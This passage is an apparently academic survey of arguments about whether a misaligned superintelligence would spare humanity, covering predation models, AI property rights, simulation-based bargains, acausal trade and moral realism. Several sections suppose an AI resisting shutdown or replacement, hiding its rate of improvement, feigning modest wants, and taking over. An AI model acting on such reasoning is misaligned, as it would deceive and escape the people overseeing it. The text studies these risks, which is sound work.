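Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Each can rob the humans in its own territory, but humans who lose everything can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI may therefore prefer to take only some of their zinc. To describe its choice, Thompson uses these quantities (S and T have different meanings here from those they had in the prisoner's dilemma):

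- **S** is what the AI gets in a period when it takes everything.
- **T** is what it gets in a period when it takes only part, so that humans stay and keep producing.
- **s** is what it gets in each period after it has taken everything and humans have moved production away.
- **δ** is its discount factor, as before.

Taking part of the zinc forever is worth T/(1−δ). Taking everything at the start is worth S + δs/(1−δ). The AI does at least as well by holding back if

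**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

The right side is the extra zinc it could grab today. The left side is the fall in its income from the first period to the next, discounted because the loss comes later.

If humans cannot stop the AI from taking their zinc, it isn't clear why they could stop it from blocking the road when they try to leave. Leaving would also help only if they had somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less because it wanted less zinc, was more benevolent or had a comparative advantage in stealing. But the rivals might equally agree not to compete, and if they were at war, Christiano's worry about AIs in a hurry would apply.

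Thompson's third AI has no rivals, and humans cannot escape it. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output because he lives off it. If the autocrat takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so an AI in this position would do better to tax them. The inequality is the same as before, except that T is now the tax and s is what the AI can take each period from people who have mostly given up producing.

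Suppose that S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5. The AI taxes if 95δ is at least 70, so δ must be at least about 0.74. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 105.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to take only part of what humans produce, since it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backups of itself. It might adopt a fixed tax schedule or cap its share so that people would trust it and produce more. He criticises proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such an AI would have less reason to hold back if it gained power. Supporters of these proposals hope that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown.

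In Thompson's last and bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future tax income to protect. Humans know that it will steal any surplus, and they respond by producing only what they need to live. This leaves very little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and then wait for humans to produce the zinc. Let **E** be what the AI gets from trading and **β** the discount factor for the wait. Let **N** be what it gets by ignoring humans and using its time and energy elsewhere. (Thompson calls this quantity I, a letter that already stands for something else in the decision rule.) Paying in advance is worth βE to the AI, so it does this if

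**β ≥ N/E**

The humans deliver what they owe because the AI would otherwise come and take what little they have. With E = 40 and N = 30, this arrangement requires β, the AI's patience, to be at least 0.75. A less patient AI leaves humans alone, and they live at subsistence. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

The argument is ingenious, but it allows the AI oddly few options. The AI could also threaten to hurt people unless they produced a surplus, and then it would not need to pay them. Or it could pay for the zinc, collect it and take the payment back, which the model rules out by ending the game at delivery.

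The ordering of the cases is also puzzling. Thompson says humans become worse off with each case, but they receive their highest payoff when they sell on credit to a patient AI, while under the patient monopolist they pay tax and get nothing in return. If people can refuse to produce for a bandit, they could presumably try refusing a monopolist too, but Thompson gives them no choices in that case.

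### If the AI can run the mines itself

All of this assumes that the AI loses income when humans stop working. Thompson's AI steals zinc that humans have already produced, but it never takes over the mine and runs it with robots. Suppose the monopolist could do this and earn 35 per period without any humans. Taking everything would then bring it 100 in the first period and 35 in each later one, compared with 30 per period from taxation. It would earn more in every period, so it would take everything at any value of δ.

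The result changes gradually as the AI gets better at replacing people. With S still at 100 and T at 30, the AI needs the following levels of patience.

| What the AI earns per period after taking everything | Lowest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | none |

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience gives the AI no reason to spare humans once it does at least as well without them. Thompson concludes that full predation requires an impatient AI and humans who can neither punish it nor leave, but he omits the possibility that a patient AI might not need humans.

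Thompson expects a superintelligence to need humans because of comparative advantage. He suggests that an AI that was better at mining might still leave the mining to humans, so that it could use its processing power for interstellar engineering or for designing tiny machines. This argument would work if the AI had a fixed amount of processing power and had to use some of it to replace each miner, but it could build more computers, and a mining robot might need very little intelligence. The AI would have to compare what a miner produces with what a machine could produce using the same energy and land. This is Yudkowsky's objection, and Thompson's model does not account for it.

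Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though it might harm humans as a side effect of its other activities, for example by polluting. Humans might then bribe it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them at low cost, and the worse the harm, the more reason humans would have to find a way to pay. But an AI that needed nothing from humans would have little use for their money, however much they offered in order to survive, and if they did own something it wanted, it could take it. An AI that didn't need human labour may also still want the land humans live on.

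He also considers what would happen if the AI enslaved people. A patient slave-owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education whenever these increased what he could extract from them over time. Thompson concludes that the AI's self-interest would shield humans from "gratuitous cruelty". The AI could still be cruel when this was profitable, and its self-interest would not protect people who were too old or ill to produce more than they consumed.

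### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Animals often live alongside much stronger ones, and Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, thinks this should make people less worried about AI. He describes three ways such relationships avoid catastrophe. In some, both sides benefit. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate plants. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. In others, avoidance takes less effort than conflict. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. In the third kind, the stronger species mostly doesn't think about the weaker one, as with humans and plankton.

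He argues that these peaceful arrangements vastly outnumber exterminations, and that we have no reason to expect different proportions with AI. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to wipe humans out, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. If anything, he expects greater ability to favor cooperation most, because people and AIs can talk to each other. Humans might gladly pay ants to work in cramped spaces if they could explain the job. Similarly, an AI that wanted a rare orchid might search for the plants itself and hire humans to dig them up. It might also keep humans around in case they became useful later.

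Counting relationships is a poor way to estimate the risk, though. Most pairs of species barely interact, so they are weak evidence about two parties that have uses for the same land and sunlight. A better comparison is with species that live where humans want to farm or build. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that many rainforest plants and animals have suffered badly from people who were merely indifferent to them. The sample is also biased toward relationships that lasted, because a species that its stronger neighbours wiped out is no longer there to observe.

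His claim that ability leaves the proportions unchanged is also doubtful. Bees benefit because humans have no cheaper way to pollinate most of their crops, and jellyfish benefit because humans have few uses for the open sea. Better technology could remove both kinds of protection. His point about future usefulness is stronger, especially for a young AI that doesn't yet know what it will need. But the AI might preserve that usefulness by keeping only a small human population, or detailed records of what humans were like.

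Brennan-Marquez also defines catastrophe narrowly. He doesn't count what humans do to mosquitoes, since mosquitoes survive as a class, and he thinks an AI might "farm" humans in a way that left them better off, much as some domesticated cats no longer have to find their own food. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think the likely outcome was terrible. But he is right that showing an AI could destroy humanity doesn't show that it would want to. An AI that wanted only to master Go might leave people alone, unless it wanted to use every computer for playing.

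### Deals made while humans have leverage

An AI that is only about as capable as humans has more reason than a superintelligence to make deals with them, since it needs things they own and they can still shut it down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose making use of the period when AIs are at this level by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can.

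Under present law, AIs belong to the companies that make them. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and an AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best to disable the other even though the fight harms both. Threatening the AI with penalties won't help much, because it already expects its owners to turn it off and so has little to lose. A right not to be shut down isn't enough either, since humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable.

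Contracts could work better because both parties gain from them. Salib and Goldstein describe a sale as another prisoner's dilemma, in which honest parties get 3 each and cheating an honest partner brings 5. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both parties do better by keeping their word. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use however it liked. If many such deals lay ahead, each side could expect to gain more from peace than from attacking. The AI would also own something a court could take away, so penalties would start to deter it.

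They concede that a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless. If the AI broke it by disempowering or destroying humanity, no working court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps no one to bring it. Peace therefore depends entirely on ordinary deals being profitable, and they stop being profitable for the AI once it can do better by itself.

A side that expects to lose power to a rival has Hobbes's reason to strike before the shift happens. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They think it undermines a bare right not to be shut down but not trade, because trade makes both sides richer.

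Trade seems to remove the motive for an early attack only if both sides expect trade to remain better than conquest. Suppose that humans expect to gain 10 a year from trading with an AI for five years, after which it will no longer need them and will take possessions they value at 100. They would lose 50 overall, so they would do better to shut the AI down now if that lost them less than 50. An AI that understood this would have reason to hide how fast it was improving.

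Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep its value for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. They mention cleaner fish, which swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth. The predator spares them because it has no other way to get its teeth cleaned, but a superintelligence could presumably make tools to do the work that humans did for it.

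Supporters of property rights for AIs have other reasons to think the arrangement might last. Today's most capable AI will one day be weaker than its successors, so it may want a general rule that protects the less capable. Humans would also become less of an obstacle as they lost influence, so the AI would have less reason to get rid of them. But AIs could adopt a rule that protected outdated AIs and not humans. European states respected one another's property much more than that of the peoples they colonised. AIs might likewise agree to divide up human land while honouring their contracts with each other. They might not have to fight for it. They could keep demanding better terms, and humans with less and less to offer might accept each demand because war would be worse.

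A more modest proposal is to find out what an AI wants and provide it if that takes few resources. The AI might want some computing time of its own, for instance, or an assurance that nobody will delete it. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 10 to it on average, so humans have to offer it something worth at least 10 to keep it from trying. If its chance rises to 90 per cent, the offer has to be worth at least 90. An AI with large ambitions would therefore need a better offer as it became more powerful, and a deal that once satisfied it may not continue to do so.

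An AI with modest wants is much easier to satisfy. If taking over the world would be worth only 12 to it, and humans give it 11, it has no reason to attempt a takeover until its chance of success exceeds about 92 per cent. If they give it the full 12, it has nothing to gain from a takeover, however powerful it becomes. It might still want control to make sure that humans kept providing what it wanted, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count, so humans would need a record of keeping their promises. They would also need to know what the AI wanted, and an AI that wanted a lot would have reason to pretend that it wanted little.

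Humans can depend less on the AI's future good behaviour by making deals in which it delivers its side while they still have leverage. A vaccine that an AI designs today will keep working after the AI has become too strong to sue, and research that helps people understand and correct later systems would also stay useful. A promise to leave Earth alone a century from now is worth much less, because by then nobody could force the AI to keep it.

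## Whether it would behave well for fear or hope of unseen powers

Once an AI dominates Earth, humans may have nothing left to offer it or threaten it with, but it still wouldn't know that it was the strongest party anywhere. Its world might be a simulation run to test it. It might meet an older civilisation in a million years. It might also care about what happens in places it can never reach, and so have reason to consider what agents there would do. If any of these parties wanted humans to live, the AI might spare humans for that reason.

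Writers on AI risk have discussed this hope since at least 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses an unfriendly AI directly and gives it instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) contains one of the most detailed proposals.

### A simulated takeover

Matolcsi's proposal starts in a world where humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims. They spread across a large part of the universe and use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with no concern for people takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

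To earn a reward, the AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

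Suppose humans in our world lose control of an AI. The AI knows someone may be running such tests, and a good test would look just like the world it sees. Matolcsi thinks a newly dominant AI couldn't tell the difference, because the simulators would be far more advanced than it was. They could interfere with its sensors or even its reasoning. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

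The AI must also bind itself before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it could find out first, it would cooperate in the simulation and take Earth in reality, so Matolcsi's simulators treat any attempt to check as a failure. As the AI later spread through space, it would become more confident that nobody was simulating anything so large, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm humans.

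Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. The AI could prove that this power was there by completing certain tasks, such as factoring very large numbers. This is a good objection to simulations built with present technology, but it is much weaker against simulators who control many galaxies.

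### What the offer is worth

Let **p** be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose makers reward it for sparing humans, **r** the reward, and **c** the cost of sparing them if the world is real. Both r and c are shares of everything the AI could otherwise obtain. Sparing humans gains r with probability p and costs c with probability 1−p, so it is at least as good as taking Earth if

**p·r ≥ (1−p)·c**

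This assumes that the AI gets nothing it values from conquering a simulation. In Matolcsi's example, the AI gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare humans if the probability that the world is simulated is at least 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

A much smaller chance p of a rewarding simulator is enough if the reward is large compared with what the AI gives up. Suppose the AI could otherwise use all the Sun's energy, so leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. If the reward is a thousandth of the total and p is one in a million, the expected reward is 10⁻⁹ of the total, about twice what the AI gives up.

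- The expected gain is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = **10⁻⁹**.
- The expected cost is almost exactly **4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**.

The gain is more than twice the cost, so the AI spares humans even though it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

These values of p and r are invented, and a larger loss from sparing Earth easily reverses the result. The AI might lose more from the delay that Soares described than from the missing sunlight. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory in the meantime, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one hundred-millionth. If the loss c is 10⁻⁸, the expected loss is ten times the expected gain, and the AI takes Earth. The simulators could change its mind by raising the reward to a hundredth of the total.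 Matolcsi proposes that they find out how much each AI minds the delay and set its reward accordingly.

Other simulators might want the opposite. Suppose there is a probability q that the AI is in a simulation whose makers will pay the same r if it *takes* Earth. It then spares humans only if

**p·r ≥ q·r + (1−p−q)·c**

With the original figures, the AI takes Earth once q is above about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the hostile simulators need to be only slightly more than half as likely as the friendly ones. Soares asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans at all, when they might reward skill at pursuing one's own goals, or filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the most obvious people to simulate Earth at this point in its history are the descendants of a civilisation like ours, who have at least as much reason to do it as an unfriendly AI. This reply is reasonable if the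 AI thinks such descendants are fairly likely to exist. It doesn't help much when p is one in a million, because the AI then has to consider many other strange possibilities that are about as likely.

Some of the competing offers could come from people. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers AIs that seek reward and might act on promises to provide it later. A rival nation could promise to reward an AI for helping to disempower the AI's developers. A misaligned AI that had already taken over could reward the systems that had helped it.

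The victorious AI could also run simulations of its own, as Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in a comment on Matolcsi's essay. Suppose humans stay in control in one world out of a thousand and run a million simulations there. If the AIs in the other 999 worlds each ran about 100,000 simulations in which young AIs could do as they liked, these would outnumber the human ones by a hundred to one. A young AI would then be about 99 per cent confident that no human was testing it. Matolcsi answered that most of the simulators' resources would go to the rewards, and that humans could offer larger rewards than the AIs. Some people would give up many planets to save Earth, but an AI that values only paperclips would never give up more than one planet to gain one. If the young AI sees a 1 per cent chance that humans are testing it, an offer of ten planets in exchange for one is too small, but an offer of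 a hundred is just enough.

### Trade without contact

Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate or affect each other still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Imagine two worlds that can never be in contact. Humans control one, and an AI that wants paperclips controls the other. The humans want the people in the AI's world to survive, and the AI wants more paperclips in either world. So the humans fill ten of their planets with paperclips, but only if they predict that the AI will spare its Earth. The AI predicts this policy and spares its Earth, so both sides get more of what they want.

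Sparing Earth doesn't cause anything to happen in the other world, but it could still be rational under some decision theories. An example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma, played against an exact copy of oneself. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of one's act. Under this theory, the copy's choice is out of one's control and defecting is better whatever the copy does, so both players defect and get 1 each. But both are running the same decision procedure on the same problem, so they will make the same choice. An agent that takes this into account cooperates and gets 3. Soares calls theories that take this into account "logical decision theories".

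Prediction of this kind doesn't require knowing everything about the other agent. *Notes on Can you control the past* distinguishes a person from the procedure they use to decide. A predictor that couldn't foresee what someone will draw on a sheet of paper might still easily predict their choice in a simple decision problem.

For an AI that reasons acausally, the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose there are 100 worlds like ours, and humans keep control in 10 of them while AIs take over the other 90. If all 90 AIs spare Earth, they give up 90 planets in total. To make this worthwhile, each of the 10 human civilisations has to give at least 9 planets in return, whether it divides them among a million simulated AIs or gives them all to one. Matolcsi accepts this but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason causally, as he thinks many people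 do, and would be more likely to cooperate if it thought it was probably in a simulation.

Philosophers dispute whether acausal reasoning is correct. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's referee report on a theory of this type proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that their account is wrong. AIs also may not reason this way in practice. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without giving its followers more resources, so selection need not favour agents that use it.

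### Who would pay for Earth

Soares favours logical decision theory but denies that it makes agents friendly. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates with others only when doing so gets it more paperclips. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma were a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the AI would defect, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI does. Humans who hope the AI will be generous in return for being built are in the same position as the rock. For the AI to spare humans, someone would have to give it something it wants on the condition that it does so.

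Humans could try to offer a deal themselves while they still had the AI locked up, releasing it in exchange for half the universe. But they would have to distinguish an AI that would keep this promise from one that would break it. If they would release either kind, an AI that wants paperclips gets twice as many by breaking its word. Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could build a friendly AI instead.

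Humans could not reward the AI out of what it gave them either. If it gave them half the universe and they returned a hundredth of the whole, it would have 0.51 of the universe instead of all of it. Soares thinks threats would work no better, because an AI that gave in to them would invite more. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten the AI, but he thinks his offer isn't a threat, since even an AI that refuses it can have a comfortable retirement on a server.

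The only buyers left are in other worlds, and Soares doubts they would spend their resources this way, because friendly civilisations could support more happy people by using their planets at home. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save Earth, and only a few of them need to do so. But they would have to keep feeling this way after they were safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, compares Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his wealth on toys.

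Soares also thinks there may be too few surviving worlds to bargain for all the others. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which quantum events keep splitting the world into branches. Someone can be 20 per cent confident that humanity will keep control of AI without believing that it does so in 20 per cent of branches. Almost all branches may already be bound for the same outcome, and we don't know which. If there is fewer than one surviving branch for every 2⁷⁵ failed ones (about 4 × 10²²), the survivors could not offer even one star for each failed branch if they gave up everything they had.

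Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt replied that Soares could hardly believe this and still think it worth working on AI safety. Small quantum events decades ago affected which people were born. If such events could change humanity's chances by no more than one part in 2⁷⁵, no individual's life work could change them by more. Soares said that the extreme odds applied to people in the last moments before defeat, and that branches that split off fifty years earlier might do much better. But the people in those branches would have many more failed worlds to save and less reason to care about ours in particular.

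Soares had also argued that survivors couldn't tell which lost civilisations had really existed, so they would waste most of their payments on ones that hadn't. Matolcsi pointed out that they could look for a real alien species that was about to lose control of its AI, and make the offer to that AI. Soares conceded that he had been wrong, but he thinks this reduces the scheme to something simpler that needs no simulation or acausal reasoning. An AI might keep its makers alive, or keep scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them.

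A commenter on Soares's original essay objected that it mostly refutes the hope of getting half the universe, when a millionth or even a trillionth of the AI's resources might be enough to keep humans alive. Soares allows that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star, though he expects humans to get nothing. The objection seems right, because showing that no one would trade for half the universe doesn't show that no one would trade for one planet.

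### Bostrom's cosmic host

The buyers discussed so far act separately, but powerful agents might also share common rules. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" for the agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. For example, we may be in a simulation, or the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

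The host could influence places it cannot reach by making its actions in its own territory depend on how it expects distant agents to behave. Its members might develop norms by dealing with each other directly or by predicting each other's choices. They might also arrive at similar values independently.

Bostrom sees both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat an agent differently depending on whether it complies. He illustrates the moral reason with a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The traveller may have a duty to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. A superintelligence could be expected to act on the prudential reason, but it might act on the moral one only if it already had moral motives. Even the prudential reason may depend on uncertainty that disappears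 as the AI learns more about its situation.

It is unclear whether the host's norms would protect humans. They might give every civilisation one vote, or they might give powerful civilisations more. Bostrom, whose main concern is what sort of superintelligence people should build, warns that caring only about humans and other life on Earth may itself be objectionable. If the host had a rule that the strong must spare the weak, a newly built AI would benefit from it, because the AI would be weak compared with the host. The AI might then follow the rule toward humans to show that it deserved the same treatment. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea of such a host is mostly unfalsifiable, and argues that the idea's assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences need better support.

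Bostrom suggests that the host would prefer new AIs to have "resource-satiable" goals, which a modest share of resources can largely satisfy. An agent with such goals would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. It would also be safer for humans, like the AIs with modest wants discussed earlier.

### What kind of treatment this would buy

An AI that spared humans for any of these prudential reasons would not value their welfare for its own sake. It would be like a driver who slows down only because the police might be watching. It would treat people however it thought the unseen power wanted them treated.

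Matolcsi offers an AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus some amount for each person it kills while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it permanently left only some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept their minds running on computers. An AI could therefore kill most of humanity and still collect a reward. He admits that the deduction would not prevent a violent takeover, because an AI racing against rivals would care much more about improving its chance of winning the universe than about losing a few planets.

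Soares expects that if aliens bought humans from an AI, the result would more likely be weird than nice, since few of the bidders would be our friends. Some might want human minds for purposes no human would choose.

These arguments have one advantage over trade and deterrence because they don't depend on humans being strong. An AI could become a million times more powerful than humanity without becoming any more powerful relative to its simulators. Greater knowledge is a bigger danger than greater power, because an AI that became certain that nobody was testing it, and that no one elsewhere would reward it for sparing humans, would lose this reason to spare them unless it had already committed to doing so.

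## Whether greater intelligence would bring moral concern

Learning more about its situation might free an AI from any fear of unseen powers, but it might also teach the AI that harming people is wrong. If there are moral truths, a mind much better than ours at discovering things should be able to find them, and perhaps it would then act on them. This reason to treat people well would become stronger as the AI became more capable. Whether this hope is reasonable depends partly on whether anyone can work out what to want by reasoning, which is an old dispute.

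### Hume and Kant

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) traces the dispute to Hume and Kant. On the Humean view, people should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but they may try to change the world to fit their desires. Reasoning helps people get what they ultimately want but doesn't determine what that is. Learning can still change what they want as a means to something else. For example, a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin will stop wanting it when he learns that it is petrol, but he will still want gin. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could learn everything about ethics and use it only to predict what people would do.

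Kantians think some things are worth doing whatever one happens to want, so the desires of rational agents should converge as they learn and reason better. Armstrong mentions one such argument, by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Every agent needs freedom and some well-being to pursue its goals, so Gewirth thinks it must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to all other agents. A Humean can deny that needing something commits an agent to claiming a right to it. An AI that wants to make paperclips needs the freedom to make them, but it can want that freedom without thinking that anyone would wrong it by taking it away. Since it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to humans.

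Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, has also argued that being a consistent agent is enough to make one moral. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls a reply by Allan Gibbard, who imagined a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible and pursues this goal with perfect consistency. If such a person is possible, consistency isn't enough to make someone moral.

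The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Kant was right about rational agents, because a machine might be very good at reaching its goals without being rational in Kant's fuller sense.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong sets the dispute about moral truth aside and asks which machines could exist. His argument has three steps.

1. **Such agents could exist in principle.** AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that maximises whatever reward its designer chooses. Nothing could do much better at this, but no computer could run it. Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a practical AI with some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent AI could have goal G must think that even this designer would fail. They must also think that a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail after a million years of trying.
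2. **People could build them at the human level.** Humans have had an enormous variety of goals, and an AI modelled on humans could have any of them. Threats extend the range further. A man with a gun to his head might devote himself to counting paperclips, and the gun wouldn't make him any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests putting both roles in one program, where a simple part measures progress toward G and punishes a cleverer part that wants to avoid punishment.
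3. **People could build them above the human level.** Suppose that someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if people did various things. A human-level AI with goal G could ask it about each available action and choose the best one for G. Together they would act like a superintelligence with goal G.

Armstrong adds that builders with immoral goals would try to stop their AI from becoming moral, so anyone who claims that every superintelligence would converge on morality must explain why all these builders would fail. He also repeats a commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it began feeding the hungry.

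The first step of Armstrong's argument is hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because an oracle might understand what the questions were for and refuse to answer. Armstrong thinks it would be strange if an agent lost the ability to predict consequences whenever it had the wrong goals, but an oracle could keep that ability and decline to use it. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't prove that people could build a superintelligence with any goal, and that real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals. His argument refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees morality, but we can't use it to estimate how often the two would go together.

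*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that intelligence and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true, but the values that guide learning need not include concern for others. For example, wolves' intelligence is closely tied to their needs, but it doesn't make them care about sheep.

### From moral truth to moral action

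The argument that a superintelligence would be moral needs three premises.

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them. This follows from a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.

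Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because every premise has to be true. Häggström is very doubtful about the first premise, as was the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought objective moral properties would be too unlike anything else we know of. Moral sceptics deny the second premise, since they think nobody can know moral truths. Externalists deny the third, because they think someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal.

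In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share even lower. Both premises therefore have serious defenders, but most experts probably don't accept both.

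Häggström gives an example of how the third premise could fail. Suppose an AI that wants only to win at Go discovers that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and kill them anyway, because it cares about Go, not the Commandments. Even if it also accepted that the Commandments are objectively true, it would still need a reason to care about that fact.

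An internalist would say that an AI that really understood that killing is wrong would be reluctant to kill. Dung grants this, and even all three premises, for the sake of argument, but he denies that it makes us safe. His example is an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but has no desire to do what is right. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong and uses the word to mean only something like "what other people call wrong". Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgment, but that wouldn't have prevented the killing.

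This reply shows that the argument depends on what it means to discover a moral truth. If it means working out which acts are right, a superintelligence could probably do it, but might not be motivated to act accordingly. If it means making a judgment that motivates one to act, the third premise is true by definition, but intelligence alone no longer gives us much reason to believe the second premise.

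Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one. A slight moral motivation might still protect humans if the AI gave up very little by sparing them, as in the decision rule's example, where a weight of 0.001 was enough.

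Thorstad points out that language models already show a good understanding of morality, so we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence would interpret its instructions as crudely as the AI in the paperclip story does. This is reassuring if the AI's goal is to do what people mean. If it isn't, that understanding might only help the AI seem trustworthy.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk uses two different notions of intelligence. As Häggström reports, they summarise that case in two premises. The first is that a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes everything humans can do with their minds, while the second is about *instrumental*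 intelligence, which is only skill at achieving given goals. Humans can think about ethics and ask whether their goals are worth having. If a superintelligence outdoes humans at everything, it should be better at this too, and might conclude that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people.

Müller and Cannon list four things that a defender of the risk argument might say in reply, and Häggström considers each of them.

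- **The AI couldn't reflect on its goals.** Häggström rejects this because a superintelligence by definition can do whatever humans can do with their minds.
- **It could reflect on them but wouldn't.** He thinks it would very likely reflect on its instrumental goals, since working out the best means to an end is part of being intelligent. How often it would question its final goals is an open question, and the answer may depend on how people design it.
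- **It would reflect but never revise them.** He thinks this is nearly right. An AI that wants paperclips would ask whether changing its goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer would usually be no.
- **It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve.

Häggström allows some exceptions to the third answer. In one of his examples, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip AI. It threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds, but promises to keep a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain, if the captive adopts its goal. The paperclip AI agrees because this leads to more paperclips, and so it comes to care about ecosystems without any moral insight.

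The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip-maximising AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had really been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not maximising paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order, if true, would call into question.

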